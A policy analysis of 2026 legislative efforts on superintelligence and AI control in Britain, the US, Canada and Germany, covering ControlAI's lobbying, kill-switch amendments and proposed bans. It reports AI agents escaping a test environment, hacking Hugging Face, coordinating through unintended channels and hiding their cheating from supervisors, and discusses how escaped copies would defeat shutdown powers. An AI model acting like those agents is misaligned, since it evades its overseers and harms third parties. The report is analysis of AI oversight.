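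ControlAI did very well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. It had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there when it began, and a subject most politicians had never considered. By contrast, Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed 61% support for the referendum it sought. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

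The assessment is less convincing when it rates the commitment that ControlAI asks of politicians as "high". The statement calls for the government to keep a promise from Labour's manifesto, which carries little risk for a Labour MP. According to the same assessment, the Big Ask's supporters only had to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that requires almost nothing of an MP. Yet a climate bill was in the Queen's Speech 18 months after that campaign began, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI waited 21 months for its own bill, which a backbencher introduced without the government's support.

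### Two debates in the Lords

In December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Hansard, the official record, reprinted in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and ControlAI helped the peers who opened them.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. He asked how ministers would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", and quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he demanded that the government declare superintelligence an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

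McCallum had been more cautious than that. The House of Lords Library briefing for the debate quotes him as saying that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never mean us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility. Fairfax recommended the film *Ex Machina* and told peers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25%. Amodei's estimate was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and ControlAI had misreported it in the same way in 2023.

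Other speeches included some of the lines that ControlAI's lobbyists recommend. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow AI instead of building it, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's guess that people understand 3% of it. Baroness Ritchie said she had learned from ControlAI's advisers that no technical solution was in sight.

Parliamentarians worried about different kinds of loss of control. Baroness Kidron, who also supports ControlAI's statement, expected AI to evade control because of how people design and buy it, not because it suddenly becomes clever. She worried about a state that depends on a few American companies and can't inspect or replace their systems, citing a £240 million defence contract with Palantir. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked about power cuts and floods.

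Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January with a question about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He said superintelligence should be developed only "in a safe and controllable manner", and compared an international agreement on it with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Of the ten speakers before the minister, Hunt, Baroness Foster, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford favoured a moratorium or prohibition. The other five thought it impossible for now, unenforceable or unwise.

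Agreeing that control mattered did not settle which policy to pursue. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, said "Control is the key issue," according to Parallel Parliament, but she didn't expect a moratorium while Donald Trump was president. She wanted British institutions to start the discussion and companies to report what they were doing with AI. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda reach superintelligence first. That is a good objection to Britain stopping alone, but it applies to the international agreement Hunt had asked for only if some countries refuse to join or cheat.

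| Debate | Speakers | Used "control" or "controllable" | Used "extinction" | Used "national security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 29 January 2026 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

These counts include quotations but not the names of organisations such as ControlAI. Fairfax's question contained both "controllable" and "control", which probably encouraged other speakers to use them. Hunt's question contained neither, yet three times as many speakers used "control" as "extinction". This must be partly because "control" is an everyday word that can be used in a speech about Palantir as well as one about rogue machines.

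The government's spokespeople, Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd, both adopted the language of control. Leong said ministers were making sure that advanced AI "remains safe and controllable", and Lloyd wanted it to be "secure and controllable". Neither mentioned extinction, and Lloyd didn't mention a moratorium, the only thing Hunt had asked her about. Campaigners who ask for control may therefore get a minister's agreement but not the policy they want.

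Some peers also made the campaign's support sound stronger than it was. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. Both claims were true, but in the statement they signed, those parliamentarians asked only for binding regulation. Goldsmith had said on 8 January that numerous parliamentarians, many of them in the room, had called for a prohibition. If he meant those who signed ControlAI's statement, he was wrong about what most of them had agreed to.

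Ministers had no settled view of whether superintelligence was possible. On 26 January, Lloyd told Hunt that people were still debating its definition and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament). Eight days later, Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament). An MP then asked how the technology department defined loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, began the answer by acknowledging that many experts take the possibility seriously (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan was then a parliamentary under-secretary and had become a minister of state by September.

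### The kill switch

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, began complaining in 2025 that his party had not kept its promise of binding regulation. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he called for rules to steer companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence". On 18 March 2026 he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help.

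NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency would mean a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored NC12.

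ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's argument that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". But the shutdown power in NC12 would be useful well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If somebody's AI agents were attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Slough, a minister could order the owner to cut the electricity. The minister could do nothing under NC12 if the data centre was in Virginia, and could not use it to stop a superintelligence that had copied itself to several countries.

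The Torchbearer paper, written in May, calls NC12 the first time that Parliament has considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but it also acknowledges that the House had not yet considered the amendment. Any MP can propose an amendment, so NC12 shows what its sponsors wanted but is little evidence of what the Commons would accept.

### Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass, because they get little time in Parliament and usually lack the government's support.

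UK Parliament (2026) listed the motion on its agenda simply as "Artificial superintelligence". Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, called the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while the law firm Pinsent Masons included the word "Security" in the title, as ControlAI does. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft the bill.

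ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 sections. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

This definition is based on power over the state and includes no test of intelligence. A system that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not threaten the authorities would be legal, while a much narrower program that adapted its attacks and could paralyse the police and the army might be a superintelligence under the bill. The definition also doesn't require anyone to have lost control. A machine that could defeat the police would count even if a criminal gang owned it and it always did what the gang told it.

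As with ControlAI's Canadian definition, the weakness is that regulators might not be able to learn what a system can do until it exists. ControlAI addresses this by proposing to restrict three kinds of "precursors".

- Resources are the inputs that developers need, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and show it to the government on request.
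- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. They count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The bill names one, AI that does a substantial part of AI research with little human approval.

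Under the bill, anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed a superintelligence, or helped to, would commit an offence. So would anyone who operated one or pursued an accelerant. A person could face up to life in prison, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. Good intentions would not be a defence, nor would following a voluntary code of practice, an approach ControlAI had opposed since 2023. The bill would also bind the Crown, so the army could not lawfully build a superintelligence in secret.

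The precursor rules would apply even to people who are not trying to build a superintelligence. Suppose a security firm in Leeds trains a model to break into networks on its own, so that the firm can find its clients' weaknesses before criminals do. The draft would treat this as helping to develop a superintelligence, because the firm set out to improve one of the listed skills. Its staff could in principle face life in prison. A supporter could reply that a model trained to break into networks is dangerous whoever owns it, and that prosecutors would use some judgement. Still, an MP who hears that a bill bans superintelligence would probably not expect it to cover this firm.

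The draft also mistakenly cites a subsection about the minister's own risk assessments in its provision for fining developers who neglect the required precautions.

Because the offences would apply only to activities in Britain, a company could move its work abroad. The bill would therefore require the home secretary to seek an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and ways of pressing other countries to join. The home secretary would have to convene at least one ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year. A government could fulfil this duty without securing an agreement.

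The Future of Life Institute's statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed. ControlAI's draft has no such condition, and Parliament would have to change the law to end the ban. The draft does not contain the word "extinction". Its opening description mentions "monitoring and control powers", where "control" means state control over developers rather than human control over machines.

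Sobel spoke about both human control of AI and national sovereignty. "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control," he told MPs, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He imagined such an AI as a rogue power inside Britain's data centres, taking over critical infrastructure and running influence operations. Then he said, "Colleagues, we need to take back control", and argued that a truly sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop such a threat.

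"Take back control" was the Leave campaign's slogan in the 2016 EU referendum. Pinsent Masons did not link Sobel's line to Brexit, and he may not have meant to either, but his next sentence appeals to sovereignty, which makes the resemblance hard to miss. The phrase fits the political sense of control better than the technical one, because companies already make the important decisions and the machine that people fear losing control of doesn't exist yet.

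### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, and Goldsmith from the Conservatives.

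This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 names, because its signatories asked for one. It also shows how much support ControlAI loses when it asks for something more specific. The campaign already had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. Even if everybody who signed the letter was among them, up to a quarter did not sign. Some may have been too busy, since the letter came out three days after the bill.

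### Why did the government refuse?

The government said the bill was not the right approach. On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was open to narrower measures against risks to national security. Ministers had explained most of their thinking elsewhere.

Ministers mainly argued that existing regulators should deal with AI at the point of use. For example, the medicines regulator can check an AI that reads scans, and the financial regulator can check one that approves loans. Leong told the Lords that a single AI law might miss something, because AI consists of many layers, from data to finished models. Clement-Jones asked whether this approach would let developers of general AI avoid regulation, and he added in the second debate that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the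 regulator.

The government's own account of the summer's incidents supports Clement-Jones's argument. On 7 September, the day before the bill, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that AI agents had broken out of a test environment, reached systems they were not supposed to reach and coordinated with one another through unintended channels. All the incidents began in testing or development, when no hospital or bank was using these systems, so rules at the point of use would have come too late.

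Narayan replied that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. That is a reason to enforce good security and perhaps not to ban anything. But he also said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, so those standards evidently fell short of the best practice he had in mind. He promised to consider strengthening them, and announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

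Narayan wrote that the ability to "understand, secure, and control" AI must advance along with its capabilities. His statement did not mention superintelligence or extinction. On another occasion, an MP asked about existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats. The minister's answer, as recorded by Westminster Brief, cited regulation at the point of use and new powers over chatbots but did not address those risks.

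Ministers also wanted the economic benefits. Lloyd told the Lords that the government aimed to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, and that this was "the way that will keep us safest of all". A country without its own AI industry might have less influence over how others build the technology. But the same reasoning gives every country a motive to keep building, which is why Hunt asked for a treaty.

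AI companies had far more opportunity than ControlAI to make their case to ministers. Torchbearer counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. It concedes that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and ministers meet companies as part of their job. Still, the gap points to a weakness in ControlAI's plan, since a government with a majority can ignore many backbenchers.

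The refusal was not quite final. Narayan wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### November

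The second reading of Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, when MPs can debate its principles, was due on 13 November. They probably never debated it, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate that the Plaid Cymru MP was due to lead six days later as the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had already announced a debate by Lake for the evening of 26 October. By the same reasoning, that debate must have been postponed or held outside the main chamber. The claim to be first also depends on the words "in the chamber", because Mohamed's debate took place in Westminster Hall a year earlier.

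Lake, who had also supported ControlAI's deepfake campaign, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that suggests loss of control without using the word "control". He also intended to ask the government to lead international cooperation through the G20. Backbench debates let MPs put pressure on ministers but don't change the law.

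The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee in October why they had left over safety. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its chair, Liam Byrne, on the need to stop companies from unleashing "dangers they cannot control".

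*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report of 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law. The missing measures include powers to inspect models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents, controls on what companies do with AI before release, and a "power to stop", which resembles NC12. None of the ten headings is a ban on superintelligence, and the report's title presents safety as a way to help growth. The government had just rejected Sobel's bill, but it could accept most of this list without contradicting itself.

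On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that he was "drawing a line in the sand" and that humans had to remain in control of AI. He read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he said that he didn't want to alarm anybody, and he credited the institute, other leaders and the AI companies with prompting him to speak.

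Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes the G20 will adopt as the "Manchester Compact". The first is "control at every level", meaning that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. This covers both alignment and controllability. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham.

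The lawmakers who wrote to him in September had asked for a bill and a treaty to ban superintelligence. He took up their suggestion of using the G20, but his four principles would still allow a company to build a superintelligence if people could control it. No 10 promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend in March. The government's own amendment would commit it to reviewing whether the new cybersecurity rules should cover government services, and its announcement did not mention a power to shut down AI.

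## How did legislators in the United States, Canada and Germany respond?

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and, in the meantime, pause work on the most advanced AI, five days before Alex Sobel introduced his bill in London. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed requiring AI companies to be able to switch their systems off and allowing the government to order them to do so. All four legislators speak of keeping AI under human control, but only Sanders and Casar propose banning superintelligence.

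### Machines humans cannot control

On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promised in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Casar wanted Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

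The sponsors did not publish the bill until 23 September, when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as still unnumbered. They have since formally introduced it, as S. 5493 in the Senate. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

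*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

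The word "match" in the summary sets a low threshold. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's wording would have outlawed it. The bill itself sets a higher threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The bill's scope still depends heavily on which humans a system has to beat, because existing models already know more law, medicine and chemistry than a typical adult.

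Neither version of the first definition mentions control. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms people at most mental work. It runs offline in one building, does nothing until somebody gives it a task, and stops whenever a supervisor presses a button, which inspectors have tested thousands of times. The system is controllable by any ordinary standard, but the bill would ban it because the first definition depends only on what a system can do.

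Suppose another company's hacking agent copies itself to computers around the world and nobody can shut it down. The agent is worse than people at nearly everything except breaking into computers. Although humans cannot control it, the first definition doesn't cover it, and the second does only if it could disempower or destroy humanity.

Casar described the ban differently in a television interview, clipped in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. He called superintelligence AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". The first system would be legal under that description, and the hacking agent might not be. Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", which covers neither of them.

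The sponsors have a good reason to define the ban by capability and mention control only in their speeches. Examiners can measure how well a system does at tax law, but nobody knows how to show in advance that a machine much cleverer than its inspectors will keep obeying them. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, a capability test bans the right machines. If control turns out to be possible, the bill would also ban obedient systems, and Congress would have to repeal the law to allow them. The Future of Life Institute's statement would let governments lift the ban in that case, if the public agreed. Sobel's definition, which depends on power over the state, would allow an obedient system from the start unless it could defeat the authorities.

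### Six warning signs

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that is not yet superintelligent but has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines the term as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six such characteristics.

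The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions.

Control matters more here, since a system that deceives its operators or rewrites itself is harder to direct and correct. The list would cover the runaway hacking agent. It would also cover the obedient system again, because any system that beats people at most mental work can presumably do AI research.

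Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list would outlaw AI already in use. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Read literally, the list would even cover a poker program that bluffs, because bluffing deceives humans. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But a laboratory that uses a general-purpose model to look for new drugs would still possess a banned system if that model could also automate AI research.

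Reason also complains that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. That provision is easier to defend, since the sponsors are worried about accidents and the law already punishes reckless drivers. But drivers know the speed limit, while an engineer would have to guess which abilities "could lead to" superintelligence.

A ban on possession might even discourage safety testing, because a company that found its model could deceive people would then know that it owned an illegal system. The sponsors seem to expect such discoveries, because they want a new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. For that to work, companies that report what they find would need some protection from prosecution.

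### The pause and the new department

The pause on advanced AI would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a threshold that PauseAI has also used. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

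The pause could end without anyone having to show that advanced AI was controllable. A president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving them vacant. The pause would therefore give Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, a reason to staff the department as fast as he can.

The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

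Sanders and Casar say the bill holds AI companies to their own promises. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outran its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Those promises support a pause, but none of the companies promised never to build a superintelligence.

Some employees of AI companies would go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, told Cappelletti's news agency that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which seems shorter than the bill's permanent one.

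### A switch instead of a ban

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

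This bill makes "loss of control" a legal ground for government action. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the secretary could act after a loss-of-control event, even if no one had died, or after unintended conduct by an AI system that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage.

Moran used the language of control to argue for continued development. The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," and adding that humans must "keep the capability to control the technology we build". His bill would therefore let a company build a superintelligence if it also built a working switch. Moran is asking for something close to the obedient system that Sanders and Casar would ban.

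| Rule or description | Highly capable system that obeys | Limited hacking agent that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, first definition | Banned | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill, second definition | Banned if it could disempower or destroy humanity | Banned if it could disempower or destroy humanity |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursors | Banned if it can automate AI research | Banned because it can hack |
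| Casar on television | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Sanders on X | Allowed | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Allowed | Government could order a shutdown, if the agent is powerful enough to be covered |

In the last case, the order would come too late for the company to obey it. A switch works on a model running on its developer's own computers, but not on copies that have escaped or that the developer has let the public download.

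The fines may also be too small. Roll Call (2026) puts them at up to $2 million a day for a company that has no switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order. For a company with sales of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the larger fine would equal a fifth of sales. A company in a close race might be willing to pay that.

### What the Hugging Face incident did

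Both bills came after the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Over a thousand agents took part, according to Axios. They were looking for answers to complete an assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the incident "unprecedented".

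Sanders and Casar used it as proof that companies were already losing control. In their announcement, they reprinted messages that the agents had sent one another, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also cited admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked other companies. In CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argued on 6 August that Congress had to act before the end of the year because advanced models were already breaking into other companies' systems.

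The incident is good evidence that developers can lose track of agents they are testing. It was not loss of control in the stronger sense, because people regained control of the agents and none of them was a superintelligence. It therefore supports better monitoring more directly than it supports a permanent ban. It is also imperfect evidence for a kill switch, because a company can't stop a hack it hasn't noticed. The Lieu–Moran bill would at least require companies to report incidents, though they could report only the ones they detected.

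### Did the incident matter more than the campaigns?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. The programme would look for dangers that include loss-of-control scenarios. The bill uses that term loosely, so a system that departs from its operators' rules can count even if they can stop it a moment later. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine as $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, 29 September 2025, and was still there in June 2026.

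Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, which would stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed it with him. The bill cites the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and its Statement on Superintelligence, along with warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is the clearest sign of the campaigners' influence on Congress, because Sanders cited them four months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

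Even the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran presented as a response to the OpenAI incident, was probably drafted before the incident became public. The published text has a drafting stamp from 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction. Politico reported on 23 July that OpenAI had disclosed the incident only days earlier.

The incident probably had more effect on timing and ambition. Sanders went from proposing a halt on data centres in March to proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence in September, and his announcement opened with companies losing control of their technology. Campaigners were already calling for a ban, and the agents' actions gave him a story that voters could follow. Without the campaigns, he might have responded with a cybersecurity bill. That is a guess, since Sanders was also hearing from scientists and AI company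 staff, and the sponsors didn't credit any campaign group in their announcement.

ControlAI's own effect on Congress is harder to see. It has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. If that total includes the 160 or so British meetings, about 140 lawmakers remain for the United States, Canada and Germany together. Even if all of them were in Congress, they would be only about a quarter of its 535 members.

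ControlAI publicly supported the Kill Switch Act, as did the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill falls far short of a ban on superintelligence, so ControlAI was accepting a smaller measure, as it did in Britain with Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns. This is risky because a legislator who has voted for a kill switch can tell constituents that AI is under control and see no need for anything stronger.

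### The case against

Trump used the word "control" to attack regulation. At the UN on 22 September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also said he would now call AI "superintelligence", because he said "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage caught on, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a bill to ban AI.

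The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to Sanders and Casar on the day of their announcement. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, whereas many of the worst risks were speculative. It said safety research should continue alongside development, and that China would not stop if the United States did, so a ban would give China the lead and leave the dangers in place.

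Casar is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, but that only partly answers the first point, because the list of precursors could cover many useful general models. Against the charge of speculation, the sponsors can cite the summer's incidents, which show that agents already evade restrictions. They would need a further argument to conclude from a hacked company that AI could end humanity. In response to the argument that safety should be left to developers, Casar said that companies don't set their own tolerance for risk in any other industry.

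The strongest argument against the bill concerns China. Sanders replied by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. But Reagan did not scrap American missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its own, whereas the bill would impose the American ban first and seek a treaty afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory domestic pause for this reason. Trump's boast that America leads China "by a lot" weakens the objection to a short pause, since a country far ahead could pause briefly and keep its lead. It does much less to weaken the objection to a permanent ban, under which any lead would eventually run out.

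By late September, AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the BBC in June that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. These statements do not amount to support for a ban, because executives can want oversight and a way to slow AI development while still wanting it to continue.

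Not everyone who fears superintelligence supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also asked for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Common Dreams reported that a milder proposal from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was announced on the same day as the ban. It relies on voluntary standards.

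Progressives kept pushing for the ban and wanted it to be a priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," said Sanders.

In an interview released on 11 November, however, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he thought might attract some Republicans. He had posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. His new proposal would stop self-improvement from going ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation", which makes it a conditional prohibition, unlike the permanent ban.

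The existing bill would be a poor model for the skinny bill because, as Reason points out, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The skinny bill would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a program, even though companies use the same models for both.

### Canada and Germany

ControlAI launched its Canadian campaign in June 2026 with support from more than 30 lawmakers. If all of them sit in Canada's Parliament, which has 343 MPs and 105 senators, they make up about 7% of it. That is far fewer than ControlAI's 125 British supporters, but the Canadians endorsed an international prohibition, not just binding regulation.

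A demand for an international treaty suits Canada, because American companies build most of the leading models and a Canadian law could not stop them. A Canadian MP who backs a treaty also puts few local jobs at risk, whereas a member of Congress from California may have to answer to thousands of constituents who work in AI. Canadian parliamentary committees have held hearings on the dangers of AI. Hearings put warnings on the official record and let sceptical members question the witnesses, but they don't commit anyone to a vote.

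In Germany, ControlAI's work was at an earlier stage, with a single employee briefing lawmakers in March 2026. German legislators are also less able to act alone, because the EU's AI Act already governs much of the field and a national ban might conflict with it. A German campaign for a ban would therefore need to persuade the federal government to seek one in Brussels, where the other member states would also have a say. The Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold Sanders and Casar chose for their pause, and its accompanying code of practice covers loss of control.

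## Does the slogan still mean anything when companies and governments use it too?

By December 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Xi Jinping and the leaders of 20 countries had all made the same demand as the campaign groups, that people stay in control of AI. None of their texts contains a call for a ban on superintelligence, so a company could agree with all of them and keep trying to build it.

### Microsoft's rules for its own models

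In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to help people keep "meaningful control over superintelligence development", according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In a Reuters interview carried by Deccan Chronicle in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The company opened the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

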